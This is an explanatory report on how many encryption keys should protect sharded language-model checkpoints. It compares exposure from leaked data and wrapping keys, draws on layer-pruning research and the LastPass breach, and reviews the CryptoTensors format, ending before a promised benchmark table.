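# How many encryption keys should protect a sharded model checkpoint?

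## What are the pieces of a sharded checkpoint, and which keys protect them?

A large language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the biggest models now have trillions of them. During training, the software periodically saves all the weights to storage, and each saved copy is a checkpoint. Engineers restart from a checkpoint after a crash, compare it with earlier ones, and eventually load one onto the servers that run the model for users. Anyone who obtains a checkpoint's files can run the model on suitable hardware, so a developer that wants to keep its weights private encrypts the files and controls who can get the keys.

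The encryption is symmetric, so the same short secret key, typically 32 bytes long, encrypts and decrypts the data. A developer could encrypt an entire checkpoint under a single key, or use a separate key for each file or each array of weights inside the files, and then have thousands of keys to manage. With more keys, a thief who steals one can read less of the checkpoint, but the developer has more records to keep and possibly more traffic to the system that protects the keys.

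### From weights to files

A model's weights are stored as named arrays, or tensors. Some are large matrices, such as the projection matrix of one layer, and some are lists of a few hundred numbers. Most open-weight developers publish them in the safetensors format. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, introduced the format to replace an older one whose files could run arbitrary code on the machine that opened them.

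Docs.rs' *Crate safetensors* specifies the layout of a safetensors file. The first 8 bytes give the length of the header in bytes. The header follows, as JSON text listing each tensor's name, number type, shape, and start and end positions. The raw weights come after it. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* shows an entry from GPT-2, an early language model. The tensor `h.10.ln_1.weight` contains 768 numbers in 32-bit format and runs from position 223,154,176 to position 223,157,248, which is 3,072 bytes, or four per number.

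Because of this layout, a program can fetch one tensor without downloading the rest. It requests the first 8 bytes, then the header, then only the data it wants. It can also load part of a tensor. Hugging Face's *Safetensors* gives code for loading only some columns of a matrix, which is useful when several processors share one model. Encrypting the whole file as one block, header included, prevents this kind of partial loading because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, the loader must decrypt everything before it can use anything.

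Large models are split across many files, so they come with an index, also in JSON, that lists each tensor on its own line with the file that contains it. Hugging Face's *Delete folder huggingface with huggingface_hub*, a page that records changes to a model's repository, includes the index for a 65.5 GB model in 14 files. The index has 778 lines, about 770 of which list tensors, with the rest opening and closing the file.

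Published files contain a finished model, but during training the weights are spread across the memory of many processors, and no single process has them all. Distributed Checkpoint, the PyTorch framework's library for saving and loading, therefore lets every process write its own part. PyTorch's *Distributed Checkpoint* (2022) describes the sequence. Each process lists the data it will write. A coordinating process merges the lists into one plan, the processes write their data in parallel, and the coordinator then saves a metadata file and marks the checkpoint as successful. This produces at least one file per process. The metadata records each tensor's full size and lists the chunks that make it up.

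A later job can load the checkpoint onto a different number of processors, which PyTorch calls resharding. Each process finds the chunks that overlap with the part of the model it needs and reads them from one or more files. The process that reads a piece of the model often doesn't correspond to the one that wrote it, so a reader may need keys that belonged to several writers.

Here, a shard is the part of a checkpoint that one process writes, and a file is one stored object. A shard may contain slices of many tensors and fill more than one file. NVIDIA's *NeMo Distributed Checkpoint User Guide*, for a training framework that can use the PyTorch format, describes a setting for the number of files each process creates, with a default of 2. Many people call each file a shard. For example, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3 GGUF*, a converted copy of a published model, uses "shards 95 and 96" to refer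 to two of the downloadable files. In PyTorch, "shard" can also mean one process's slice of one tensor. The number of keys required by "a key per shard" therefore varies greatly with the definition used.

### Data keys, wrapping keys and root keys

A data key (data encryption key, or DEK) encrypts the weights. It has to be available whenever someone loads the model, but a readable copy next to the files would make the encryption pointless. Developers therefore usually encrypt the data key with a second key, called a wrapping key (key encryption key, or KEK). The topmost wrapping key, called the root key, stays inside a key service (key management service, or KMS), which checks callers and wraps or unwraps keys for them. In the simplest arrangement, the root key wraps the data keys directly, but a developer can add more levels of wrapping keys in between.

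With two levels, writing one encrypted file goes like this:

1. The writing process obtains a fresh random data key. It can generate the key itself or ask the key service for one.
2. It encrypts the contents of the file with the data key, usually with a cipher called AES-GCM. The cipher also takes a nonce, a value that must never repeat under the same key. It produces scrambled data of the same length as the original and a 16-byte tag, with which a reader can later detect tampering.
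3. It sends the data key to the key service and receives a wrapped copy, encrypted under the root key. A service that generated the data key in step 1 can hand over both copies at once.
4. It stores a key record, which consists of the wrapped data key, an identifier for the root key, the nonce, the tag and the name of the piece to which they belong.
5. It erases the readable data key from its memory.

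To read the file, a loader fetches the key record and sends the wrapped key to the key service. The service checks who is calling and whether the policy allows the request, then unwraps the key and returns it. The loader then decrypts the data and verifies the tag. The weights never pass through the key service, which handles a few dozen bytes however large the file is.

A writer can also attach an encryption context to the wrapped key, such as `checkpoint = 41000`. These values need not be secret. The service unwraps the key only for a caller that supplies the same values, and an administrator can write policies that check them.

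The best public description of how such a scheme fits inside a file format is *Parquet Modular Encryption*, the encryption specification for Apache Parquet, a format widely used for analytics that stores tables of data rather than models. Parquet allows either the key service to wrap keys or the writer to retrieve the wrapping key and wrap them locally. Local wrapping requires fewer requests to the service, but it puts the wrapping key in the memory of an ordinary machine, so that key no longer counts as a root key in the sense above.

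The specification also contains a warning that applies equally to checkpoints, which use the same cipher. AES-GCM detects changes within an encrypted piece of data, but it cannot by itself detect that someone has replaced the piece with another encrypted under the same key. Suppose a developer uses one data key for a series of checkpoints. An attacker who has no key but can write to storage could replace a tensor in the current checkpoint with one from last month's, along with its nonce and tag, and the loader would accept it. Parquet prevents this by including the file's identity and the piece's position in the tag calculation, so that a piece in the wrong place fails the check. Developers need this protection more when one key covers many pieces.

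### Three choices that are easy to confuse

The developer has to make three separate decisions: how much data one data key encrypts, how many data keys one wrapping key covers, and what the access policy can refer to. A phrase such as "a key for every tensor" does not settle all three.

A loader can read one layer of a checkpoint without decrypting the rest, even when a single data key protects the whole checkpoint, because one key can encrypt many pieces separately, each with its own nonce and tag. In Parquet, for example, the key for a column encrypts each page of that column separately, so a reader can fetch and decrypt a single page. A checkpoint under one key can likewise keep the partial loading that safetensors allows, provided that the writer encrypts each tensor, or each block of a few megabytes, separately. Using more data keys limits what a thief can read with one of them, but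 what a loader can skip depends on how finely the writer divides the data for encryption.

A wrapping key can expose more data than any one of the data keys it wraps. Suppose a developer gives each tensor its own data key but wraps the data keys for every checkpoint it has ever saved under one root key. Someone who steals a data key from memory can decrypt one tensor, but someone who steals the credentials of a process that may unwrap with the root key can ask the service for all the data keys in turn. Giving each tensor its own data key doesn't limit the second theft, but using separate wrapping keys for different checkpoints or projects might.

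A key service has no access to the files or information about the model's layers and experts, so its policies can refer only to callers, root keys and, where the service supports it, values in the encryption context. If a developer protects 50,000 tensor keys with one root key, and the policy only lists who may use that root key, every reader on the list can read all 50,000 tensors. To give readers access to different tensors, the developer must either use different wrapping keys or record in the encryption context which tensors each data key belongs to and have the policy check that value. No policy can limit a reader to part of what a single data key encrypts, so a reader who receives the one key for a checkpoint can decrypt all of it.

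Parquet lets a writer encrypt each column with the same key, with a different key or not at all, but its specification leaves the key-wrapping method and the authorisation service to whoever builds the system.

Zhu and colleagues describe AI developers' own practices only in general terms, saying that large organisations rely on private clouds, custom communication protocols, encrypted delivery and legal agreements. They do not specify how many keys any developer uses for its weights or how much each key covers.

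### An invented example, and some real models

Round numbers make the choices easier to compare. The following example is invented, and it stays the same throughout.

A model has 1 trillion parameters of 2 bytes each, so one checkpoint takes 2 TB. It has 64 layers and 50,000 tensors, which average 40 MB each. During training, 500 processes each write a 4 GB shard as four 1 GB files, for a total of 2,000 files per checkpoint. The developer keeps 1,000 checkpoints, which take 2,000 TB, and stores a full copy of them in each of three regions. It runs 100 serving replicas, each of which loads all the weights.

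| One data key for each | Weights under one key | Data keys for one checkpoint | Data keys for 1,000 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 2 TB | 1 | 1,000 |
| Shard | 4 GB | 500 | 500,000 |
| File | 1 GB | 2,000 | 2 million |
| Tensor | 40 MB on average | 50,000 | 50 million |

The keys take up almost no storage. At 32 bytes each, 50,000 keys total 1.6 MB, compared with 2 TB of weights. Even if each full key record were ten times as large, the total would still be negligible. If small pieces add significant overhead, it must come from requests to the key service and the work of keeping the records correct.

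The example counts only weights, but a checkpoint from which training can resume also contains the optimizer state, the values that the training algorithm maintains for the parameters it updates. PyTorch's sample code saves both. The example's figure of 50,000 also counts whole tensors. If the training software cut every tensor into 500 slices, one for each process, a single checkpoint would contain 25 million slices. The developer would then have to choose between a key for each slice and a key for each tensor that 500 processes share while they write. A shared key requires some way of getting it to all 500 processes. Keys for shards and files don't require this, because one process writes each shard from start to finish.

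The ciphers also set a minimum number of keys. The standard for AES-GCM, which Apache Parquet quotes, allows at most 2^32 encryptions, about 4.3 billion, with one key. If the writer encrypts in 1 MB blocks, each checkpoint in the example takes 2 million encryptions, so one key could serve for some 2,100 checkpoints. With 64 KB blocks, one key would last for about 140 checkpoints, and the 1,000 checkpoints would need at least eight keys.

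The example has many files and rather few tensors compared with published models. Liu's *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905* reproduces the description of a model by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI that also has 1 trillion parameters, in 61 layers. Its weights fill 62 files. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the copy on Hugging Face takes up 1.56 TB in 96 weight files, most of them about 17 GB. With one key per file, these models would need 62 and 96 keys, while the example would need 2,000. The example probably has more files because it follows a training job in which hundreds of processes write at once, whereas the published models are packed into fewer, larger files for people to download.

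The example's 50,000 tensors, by contrast, is probably a low count for a model of this size. The Kimi models are mixtures of experts. Most of their layers contain hundreds of small networks, called experts, and each word fragment passes through only a few of them. An index on Hugging Face for a much smaller model of this type lists three separate matrices for each expert. If Kimi K2 follows the same pattern, its 384 experts in each of 60 layers (the remaining layer has none) account for 69,120 tensors alone. The index file in Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.7 Code*, a later model, suggests an even higher count. It is 23.6 MB, and at roughly 100 bytes per line it would have more than 200,000 entries. Compressed formats often store scaling factors as additional tensors, which could explain the gap. The overhead of tensor keys could therefore be several times what the example implies.

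The count also depends on the file format. In the converted copy of Kimi K3, the uploader stacked all 896 experts of a layer into one tensor for each kind of matrix. The language part of the model has 2,573 tensors, of which 276 are stacks containing a total of 247,296 expert matrices. If a developer gave each tensor its own key, the unstacked version would need about a hundred times as many keys as the stacked one, although the architecture is the same.

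## What does an attacker get from one leaked key?

A data key opens only what the developer encrypted with it. A wrapping key opens every data key beneath it and, through them, all the weights they protect. In the invented example, with its 2 TB checkpoints, one leaked key exposes these amounts:

| Leaked key | Weights exposed | Share of one checkpoint | Share of all 1,000 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
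| Data key for a tensor | 40 MB on average | 0.002% | 0.000002% |
| Data key for a file | 1 GB | 0.05% | 0.00005% |
| Data key for a shard | 4 GB | 0.2% | 0.0002% |
| Data key for a checkpoint | 2 TB | 100% | 0.1% |
| Wrapping key for one layer | 31 GB on average | 1.6% | 0.0016% |
| Wrapping key for one checkpoint | 2 TB | 100% | 0.1% |
| Wrapping key for all checkpoints | 2,000 TB | 100% | 100% |

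The copies in three regions hold the same weights, so they don't increase these figures, but they give an attacker three places to steal the files from.

An attacker who has a data key learns nothing about the weights without the ciphertext, the encrypted data. A wrapping key is useful only to someone who also has the wrapped data keys, but developers often keep those beside the files. Backendal, Günther and Paterson describe this as the normal arrangement in cloud storage. An attacker can steal the key and the files in either order and months apart, so someone who copied the encrypted files last year can still use a key that leaks today.

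Keys leak more easily than weights because a 32-byte key fits in a line of a log file, while 2 TB of outgoing traffic may attract attention. *QUICKeR* (Lim, Goh et al., 2024), a proposal for changing keys on stored data, treats some key leakage as inevitable and lists mismanaged keys, side channels and software bugs among the causes.

The usual argument for having each key protect only a little data follows from the top half of the table. *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (2026), a storage design for small businesses, gives every stored object a fresh data key, so one leaked data key exposes one file. Backendal and colleagues report that best practice is a separate key for each file or even for parts of a large file, and Google says that a key for each chunk of data confines a compromise to that chunk. This reasoning is correct for one leaked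 data key, but whether it helps a developer depends on how often data keys leak one at a time.

### Which keys leak together?

An attacker who breaks into a machine can take all the keys in its memory, so the exposure depends on how many keys the machine held. In the example, a training process writes one 4 GB shard and a serving replica loads the entire model:

| One data key for each | Keys held by a training process | Exposure | Keys held by a serving replica | Exposure |
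|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 TB | 1 | 2 TB |
| Shard | 1 | 4 GB | 500 | 2 TB |
| File | 4 | 4 GB | 2,000 | 2 TB |
| Tensor, if each shard holds whole tensors | about 100 | 4 GB | 50,000 | 2 TB |
| Tensor, if all processes hold a slice of each | 50,000 | 2 TB | 50,000 | 2 TB |

Giving each shard its own key limits how much data a leak exposes during training. With one key for the whole checkpoint, all 500 processes must hold it while they write, and a leak from any of them exposes 2 TB. With shard keys, the same leak exposes 4 GB. If each process independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaking its keys during a save, the chance that at least one leaks is about 0.5%. The expected exposure per save is then about 10 GB with a checkpoint key, 500 times the 20 MB expected with shard keys.

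Using a separate key for each file in a shard adds little further protection. If a process holds all four of its file keys at once, an attacker who compromises it gets the same 4 GB as with a single shard key. The attacker would get less only if the process erased each key before creating the next, and even then an attacker with lasting access could collect the keys in turn.

Using one key per tensor can expose more of the checkpoint than using one key per shard. If the training software cuts every tensor into 500 slices, and the slices of a tensor share a key, every process needs all 50,000 keys. One compromised process then exposes the whole checkpoint, just as it would with a single key. A developer who wants each key to cover less data, to limit theft during training, should therefore assign keys according to what each process writes, which in this case means by shard or file.

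The calculation also depends on keys leaking independently. If a bug makes the training software print keys to a shared log, all 500 shard keys leak together, and the attacker can read 2 TB. Hundreds of processes running the same code are quite likely to fail in the same way.

The number of data keys makes almost no difference on a serving replica, because the replica needs every weight and so obtains every key. It can erase each key after decrypting the corresponding tensor, which helps if, for example, a crash report captures its memory at one moment during loading. But with any of the four choices of data key, an attacker who controls the replica can read the decrypted weights directly or use the replica's credentials to request the keys again from the key service.

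Dividing a replica among several machines can restore some of the benefit. If eight machines each load an eighth of the layers and can obtain only the keys for those layers, an attacker who breaks into one machine gets 250 GB. Many serving systems instead give each machine a slice of every matrix, so with tensor keys, each machine would need all 50,000 keys.

A leaked wrapping key also exposes every data key it wraps, however little data each one protects. If one wrapping key covers all 50 million tensor keys, an attacker who gets it can read 2,000 TB. Using a separate wrapping key for each checkpoint limits the loss to 2 TB. The review *Quantum-Resistant Networks* (2026) makes the general point that wrapped keys are only as secure as the protection and management of the keys that wrap them.

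The risk is greatest for wrapping keys that ordinary machines hold in memory, as in Parquet's local wrapping. An attacker who copies such a key can unwrap data keys on their own computer, so the key service can't refuse or log the attempt.

### What is part of a model worth?

A thief cannot run the model with one 40 MB tensor or even one 4 GB shard, which is about an eighth of a layer if the shard holds whole tensors, but either piece may still have some value. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that reverse-engineering all the parameters of a billion-parameter model remains impractical, but that recovering key components can help attackers plan targeted attacks or give them a competitive advantage. Reverse engineering is a harder way to get weights than decrypting them, and the survey doesn't estimate what a component is worth.

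There is far more evidence on the opposite situation, in which someone has most of a model but lacks a few parts. This could happen if a developer noticed a theft and cut off access after the attacker had fetched, say, 80% of the keys. Researchers create similar conditions through layer pruning, in which they remove whole layers to make a model smaller and faster, then measure how well the rest works.

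A model can often still work with some layers missing because each layer adds its result to its input. *QTALE* (2026) writes this as x<sub>l+1</sub> = x<sub>l</sub> + f<sub>l</sub>(x<sub>l</sub>), where x<sub>l</sub> is the input to layer l and f<sub>l</sub> is the layer's computation. When f<sub>l</sub>(x<sub>l</sub>) is small compared with x<sub>l</sub>, the next layer receives nearly the same input whether or not layer l is there. According to *QTALE*, accuracy typically falls significantly once more than about 20% of the layers are missing, which would be 13 of the 64 layers in the example.

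That threshold hides large differences between layers and between tasks. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) removed one layer at a time from models and tested them on school mathematics, programming and summarising. Some layers hardly mattered, including early ones in Qwen models and some deeper ones in Llama models. Removing others sharply lowered the mathematics and programming scores, although text-classification tests had shown much less damage.

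A small model could lose even less. In *Scalpel and Brush* (2026), an AI agent tried to remove as many layers as possible from a model of about 1.6 billion parameters, where each layer held 3% of the total. The output had to stay close to the original on three types of task, and the agent could adjust up to 131,072 of the remaining weights to repair the damage. It managed to remove one layer. Without repair, the model got 74% of answers right on one type of task after losing its most dispensable layer, and 26% after losing a second.

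Larger models can work with a larger share of their layers missing, especially on narrow tasks. *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs* (2026) examined language models adapted to transcribe speech. After some retraining, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters stayed within the researchers' tolerance with only 63.8% of their layers, while models with 1 to 1.5 billion needed 86.5%. With 28.6% of its layers missing, one 7-billion-parameter model got 5.93% of words wrong when the researchers retrained only the language model, and 2.36% when they also retrained the component that feeds speech into it. A thief who wanted only a transcription tool could apparently do without a third of the weights after retraining.

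Repairing a model with missing layers also has limits. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) removed 25%, 50% and 75% of Llama-3-8B, then retrained the remainder on eight tasks, with ten passes over each task's training data. After retraining, two ways of choosing which layers to remove performed about equally with 25% missing, but with 50% missing the better choice kept its lead, so retraining no longer made up for losing the wrong layers. *Ghosted Layers* (2026) removed 15 of a 14-billion-parameter model's 40 layers and repaired it without further training. The repaired model's average accuracy was 43.61%, against 40.08% for the next-best repair method. These scores don't show that either method recovered most of the original model's ability.

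Most of these experiments damage the model less than a theft would, because the researchers could choose the layers that mattered least and had the complete model to guide them. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried every combination of layer groups in four model families, about 53,000 pruned models in total. They found that the best layers to remove depend on the repair that follows. These layers were scattered through the model when there was no repair, but formed one continuous block when a simple linear calculation replaced them. One of their fast methods for finding that block starts by running the intact model, which a thief with missing layers doesn't have.

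To use fewer keys by giving separate ones only to the most valuable layers and protecting the rest with one key, a developer would have to know which layers a thief could least do without. That depends on how the thief repairs the model. In Su and colleagues' tests, choosing layers without considering the repair missed the best achievable result by up to 189%.

A study of hardware failures comes closer to the problem of missing weights. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *All is Not Lost*, wanted to continue a training run after some machines had failed and taken a block of consecutive layers with them. Their method, CheckFree, fills the gap with a weighted average of the blocks on either side, and training then continues. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 24 layers in six blocks, and simulated a 16% chance per hour that a block would disappear. After 30,000 training steps,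 they measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

| Training run | Arxiv | Gutenberg | OpenWebText | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without failures | 12.25 | 13.32 | 16.07 | 19.85 |
| Failures, repaired with CheckFree+ | 12.46 | 13.46 | 17.07 | 20.86 |
| Failures, repaired with CheckFree | 13.33 | 14.58 | 17.59 | 21.36 |

With CheckFree, perplexity was 8 to 9% higher than in a run without failures, even though whole blocks had been lost repeatedly. CheckFree+, which can also replace the first and last blocks, came within 1 to 6% of the failure-free run. It can replace those blocks only because training regularly swaps the order of the outer blocks, so their neighbours learn to replace them. Neither version can replace two adjacent blocks that are lost at the same time.

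The method requires training the stolen model, so a thief would need suitable data and enough processors. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, that is a serious obstacle, though perhaps not for a government or a rival developer. The largest models in any of these experiments had 27 billion parameters, so we can only guess how a model of the example's size would respond. The experiments also removed whole layers, so they provide little evidence about a checkpoint in which every shard holds a slice of every tensor. A thief who lacked one shard of that checkpoint would have a gap in every matrix of the model.

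Some developers who ship models to phones and other devices protect the weights with lightweight scrambling instead of full encryption. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) attacked such schemes and recovered the hidden structure almost completely at each stage in a test on BERT-Base, a small older language model. The study also proposes a stronger scheme, but claims resistance only to the attack it tested. With AES-GCM, someone without the key learns nothing useful from the encrypted weights. A developer that encrypts some tensors and scrambles the rest should assume that a capable thief can read the scrambled ones.

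The value of stolen weights doesn't rise in proportion to the number of bytes stolen. A few percent of the weights are nearly useless for running the model, so keys that each decrypt only a small part of the checkpoint are valuable when they limit a thief to that much. A developer shouldn't rely on having stopped a theft at 90%, because the thief may be able to do without the missing weights or replace them.

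### Do neighbouring checkpoints count as separate secrets?

With one key per checkpoint, a single leaked key can give an attacker a working model, because any late checkpoint is one. The second-to-last checkpoint is almost as useful to an attacker as the last. The leak exposes only one of 1,000 checkpoints, or 0.1% of the archive, but that percentage understates the damage.

Measurements of the similarity come mainly from people trying to save storage space. *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025) compressed the bitwise differences within four pairs of consecutive checkpoints of Amber, an open model with 6.74 billion parameters. For later checkpoints, the differences compressed to as little as 38% of their original size, or about 6 bits for each 16-bit weight. At that rate, a thief who already had one of the example's checkpoints would need about 760 GB of information to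 reconstruct the next, instead of 2 TB.

This understates how similar the models are in use, because a change in the last bit of a number counts as a difference even when it hardly alters the number. *ULPack* (2026), another compression study, compares the values themselves and describes consecutive checkpoints as numerically close. It found that the size of a weight's earlier value strongly predicts how far the weight will move, increasingly so as training progresses. Neither study measured how well an older checkpoint performs in place of a newer one. That must depend on how far apart they are in training, since checkpoints from the first and last weeks of a run are very different models.

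The similarity between checkpoints also matters for keys that each protect less data, because an attacker can combine pieces from different checkpoints. If every checkpoint is sharded in the same way and one randomly chosen shard key leaks from each of the 1,000 checkpoints, the attacker can read 4 TB, or 0.2% of the archive. But any given shard position has only a (1 − 1/500)<sup>1000</sup> chance, about 13.5%, of never being leaked, so the attacker has at least one version of about 86% of the model. If the same process leaks its key every time, the attacker has 1,000 versions of the same 0.2% of the model.

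A patchwork from an entire run would probably work badly, since its parts come from very different stages of training. One assembled from a few neighbouring checkpoints late in the run might work much better. Blagoev and colleagues' model recovered from having entire blocks replaced with averages of other blocks, and an earlier version of the same block should be a closer match than such an average. Their experiments didn't mix checkpoints, so this is an inference.

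Developers can also store only the differences between checkpoints. *Lossless Compression for LLM Tensor Incremental Snapshots* (2025) studied how well such differences compress, with the aim of saving checkpoints more often. An attacker who has only the key to a set of differences can't recover a whole model. The key to the full checkpoint they build on is more valuable, because it exposes a model close to all the checkpoints that follow soon after.

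### How did stolen keys open LastPass's backups?

In 2022, an attacker stole copies of customer backups from LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords. LastPass had encrypted the backups with a key that it stored in encrypted form, and the attacker collected, one by one, the parts needed to decrypt the backups.

LastPass's chief executive described the theft in two posts. According to the first, *12-22-2022* (Toubba, 2022), an attacker stole source code and technical information in August and used them to target another employee. The attacker obtained a storage access key and two keys for decrypting the storage containers from that employee, then copied backups from the storage. According to the second, *03-01-2023* (Toubba, 2023), these included backups of all customer vault data. A vault holds one user's stored passwords. The attacker also took an encrypted database of login security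 data. LastPass had stored the key to that database separately, but the attacker stole it in the same incident.

The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, fined LastPass's UK business £1.2 million. According to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025), LastPass kept its backups in Amazon's cloud storage and secured the storage areas with a key of its own. It kept an encrypted copy of that key with its source code. The key needed to decrypt that copy, in effect a wrapping key, was in the work vaults of four senior engineers.

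The attacker first got the encrypted storage key by copying 14 of about 200 source code repositories. In response, LastPass replaced credentials that had been readable in the code and, between 16 and 18 August, the storage access keys. It believed the storage key was still safe because the attacker had only the encrypted copy. On 20 August, the attacker exported one engineer's vault, which contained both the decryption key and an access key. The attacker kept copying backups until 22 September.

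More data keys would not have stopped this. If LastPass had encrypted each backup with its own key and wrapped all those keys under the one in the engineers' vaults, an attacker who stole the wrapped copies could have unwrapped them all. OIPC (2023), the privacy regulator of Alberta, Canada, quotes a LastPass statement that the vault's contents also included keys to the production backups, other cloud storage and some critical database backups. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reports that LastPass's parent company, GoTo, also lost encrypted backups and an encryption key from storage that the two companies shared.

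A second layer of encryption protected part of the data. Toubba says the passwords, usernames and notes in each vault stayed encrypted under a key derived from the user's master password, which LastPass never had. Website addresses lacked this second layer. The ICO found no evidence that the attacker had read decrypted vault contents, but an attacker with a copy of a vault can keep guessing weak master passwords.

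Model weights have no natural equivalent to those user keys. A developer's own servers must decrypt every weight to run the model, so the developer has to keep all the keys. It can still avoid encrypting them all under one wrapping key or giving any one employee access to all of them.

### Why doesn't re-wrapping undo a leak?

After a leak, a developer can re-wrap a data key by unwrapping it and wrapping it again under a new wrapping key. This changes a few dozen bytes in the key record but leaves the data key and the encrypted weights unchanged, so someone with a copy of the data key can still decrypt the file without the wrapped copy in the key record.

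Routine rotation of a root key doesn't help either. AWS's documentation says that rotation neither replaces existing data keys nor re-encrypts the data, and that it "will not mitigate the effect of a compromised data key". The old wrapping key usually stays active too. Google Cloud's *CMEK key rotation* explains that earlier versions are kept active to unwrap the data keys they wrapped.

To make the leaked data key useless against stored files, the developer has to re-encrypt the weights:

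1. Generate a new data key.
2. Decrypt the exposed weights with the old key and encrypt them with the new one.
3. Wrap the new key and write a new key record.
4. Replace the encrypted files in all three regions.
5. Delete every remaining copy of the old ciphertext, including backups and earlier versions that the storage system has kept.

When each key covers less data, a leak requires less re-encryption. In the example, a leaked file key requires the developer to re-encrypt 1 GB and write 3 GB across the regions, compared with 2 TB and 6 TB for a leaked checkpoint key. Tensor keys reduce this work less than they reduce exposure, because cloud storage usually replaces whole objects, so changing one 40 MB tensor means rewriting its entire 1 GB file. If the key to all 1,000 checkpoints leaks, the developer must re-encrypt 2,000 TB, which takes about 56 hours at an assumed 10 GB per second, compared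 with a little over three minutes for one checkpoint.

Re-wrapping the data keys is enough after a wrapping key leaks only if the attacker has not already obtained any of the wrapped data keys. The developer can then re-wrap them and delete all the old wrapped copies, leaving nothing the leaked key can decrypt. It is hard to confirm that the attacker has no wrapped keys when they are stored next to the files, because anyone who could copy the files could also copy the keys. Re-wrapping would not have been enough for LastPass, because the attacker already had the encrypted storage key.

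Google Cloud's *Re-encrypting data* advises customers who suspect unauthorised use of a key to re-encrypt the data it protects, then disable the old key version or schedule its destruction. In the small-business design in *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management*, operators who suspect that the main secret key has leaked instead create a new one for future files and keep the old one for existing files. Anyone who has the old key can still read every existing file they can reach, although the paper presents avoiding re-encryption as an advantage.

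Re-encryption works only against an attacker who hasn't yet copied the files. LastPass could tell its customers to change their passwords, which would make the stolen ones useless, but a stolen model keeps working even after the developer re-encrypts the original.

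## What does a key for every tensor cost in a working file format?

CryptoTensors, a file format that Zhu and colleagues proposed in December 2025, gives every tensor its own data key. They built a working library and timed it on models with up to 32 billion parameters, so their results are the most direct evidence of how much time and space tensor keys take. In their tests, encrypted models took much longer to load, but most of the extra time came from copying data in memory, and the keys took up almost no space. The format wraps all the data keys in a file under one master key, so a reader who can decrypt one tensor can decrypt every tensor in that file.

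### What does the file contain?

A CryptoTensors file has the same layout as a safetensors file. The format keeps the nonces and tags in the header, and encryption doesn't change the length of the weights. An ordinary safetensors program can therefore open the file and locate each tensor, but the weights it reads are scrambled.

The format adds four fields to the header:

- `__crypto_keys__` identifies the master key and the signing key, and can include an address for fetching them.
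- `__encryption__` holds a key record for each encrypted tensor, with the wrapped data key, the nonce and tag for the weights, and another nonce and tag for the wrapped key.
- `__policy__` holds the access rules. The program loading the file checks some of them, and a key broker, a remote service that releases keys, checks the others.
- `__signature__` holds a digital signature that covers the rest of the header, so a reader can detect changes to it.

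The paper by Zhu and colleagues leaves the header readable so that existing tools can find tensors in the file. The documentation for the current library, which builds on that paper, contradicts this in one sentence: "the entire header is encrypted using the master decryption key". But the same page specifies the header as JSON text that must begin with a curly bracket, and a loader has to read the key identifiers in the header before it can look up the master key. The sentence is probably a loose description of the wrapped data keys. A developer should assume that anyone with the files can see each tensor's name, number type and shape, which reveal how many layers and experts the model has and how large they are.

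### How does a program save and load a model?

To save a model, the developer supplies a master key, a private signing key, the access rules and, if only some tensors need protection, a list of those tensors. The library then does the following:

1. It generates a random data key and a nonce for each tensor.
2. It copies the tensor in memory and encrypts the copy with the data key.
3. It wraps the data key under the master key and adds the key record to the header.
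4. It signs the finished header and inserts the signature.
5. It writes the header and the encrypted tensors to the file.

Loading goes like this:

1. The loader reads the header. If `__crypto_keys__` is missing, it treats the file as ordinary safetensors.
2. It fetches the key for checking signatures and verifies the header.
3. It checks the local access rules, which may require a particular device, for example.
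4. It obtains the master key. If a key broker holds the key, the loader sends it the header and measurements of the machine. The broker verifies the signature, applies its own rules and returns the master key.
5. When the program first uses a tensor, the loader decrypts it with that tensor's data key, checks the tag and keeps the readable copy in memory for later use.

The signature prevents the substitution that Parquet's specification warns about. The encryption code in version 0.2.3 of CryptoTensors doesn't include a tensor's name or position in the tag calculation, but an attacker who swaps in another tensor's data would also have to change the tag in the signed header. The attacker could still replace a whole file with the corresponding file from an older checkpoint, because the older file's signature is also valid. The paper describes no field that ties a file to its checkpoint. A developer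 could add the training step to the signed header and have the loader check it.

### What can someone with the master key read?

A loader that has the master key can unwrap every key record in the file. It decrypts tensors only when the program requests them, which saves time and memory but doesn't restrict which tensors the program can request. The broker's decision to release or refuse the master key therefore applies to the whole file. The local access rules don't change this, because someone with the master key can write a loader that ignores them.

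The current CryptoTensors library may also hold more keys in memory than it is using. According to comments in its source code, it unwraps the tensors' data keys when it loads the header and keeps them ready for decryption. If so, a program that needs only one tensor holds the data keys for every tensor in the file, and an attacker who captures its memory gets them all.

The master key leaves the key service, so it isn't a root key in the sense used here. According to the library documentation, a program can load it from sources such as environment variables and files. This arrangement needs only one key request for a whole file, but it puts the master key on every machine that reads the file.

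The master key is also present on every machine that writes an encrypted file, since the library uses the same symmetric key to wrap and unwrap data keys. If the 500 training processes in the example all used one master key, a compromise of any of them would expose the full 2 TB checkpoint, just as with a single data key. The developer could instead give each process its own master key, since the library accepts a different one for every file it saves. A compromise of one process would then expose only 4 GB, as with shard keys, but that reduction would come from the separate master keys, and the 100 or so tensor keys under each would add little.

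### How much slower are encrypted models?

Zhu and colleagues tested six Qwen3 models on a server with 512 GB of memory and a hard disk, and averaged 20 runs of each measurement. They compared the original safetensors library, their own library with encryption off, and their own library with every tensor encrypted under AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. With encryption off, their library was about as fast as the original.

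The table compares the original library with the encrypted version. All times are in seconds, and the saving times are for PyTorch. NumPy, like PyTorch, is a framework for working with arrays of numbers.

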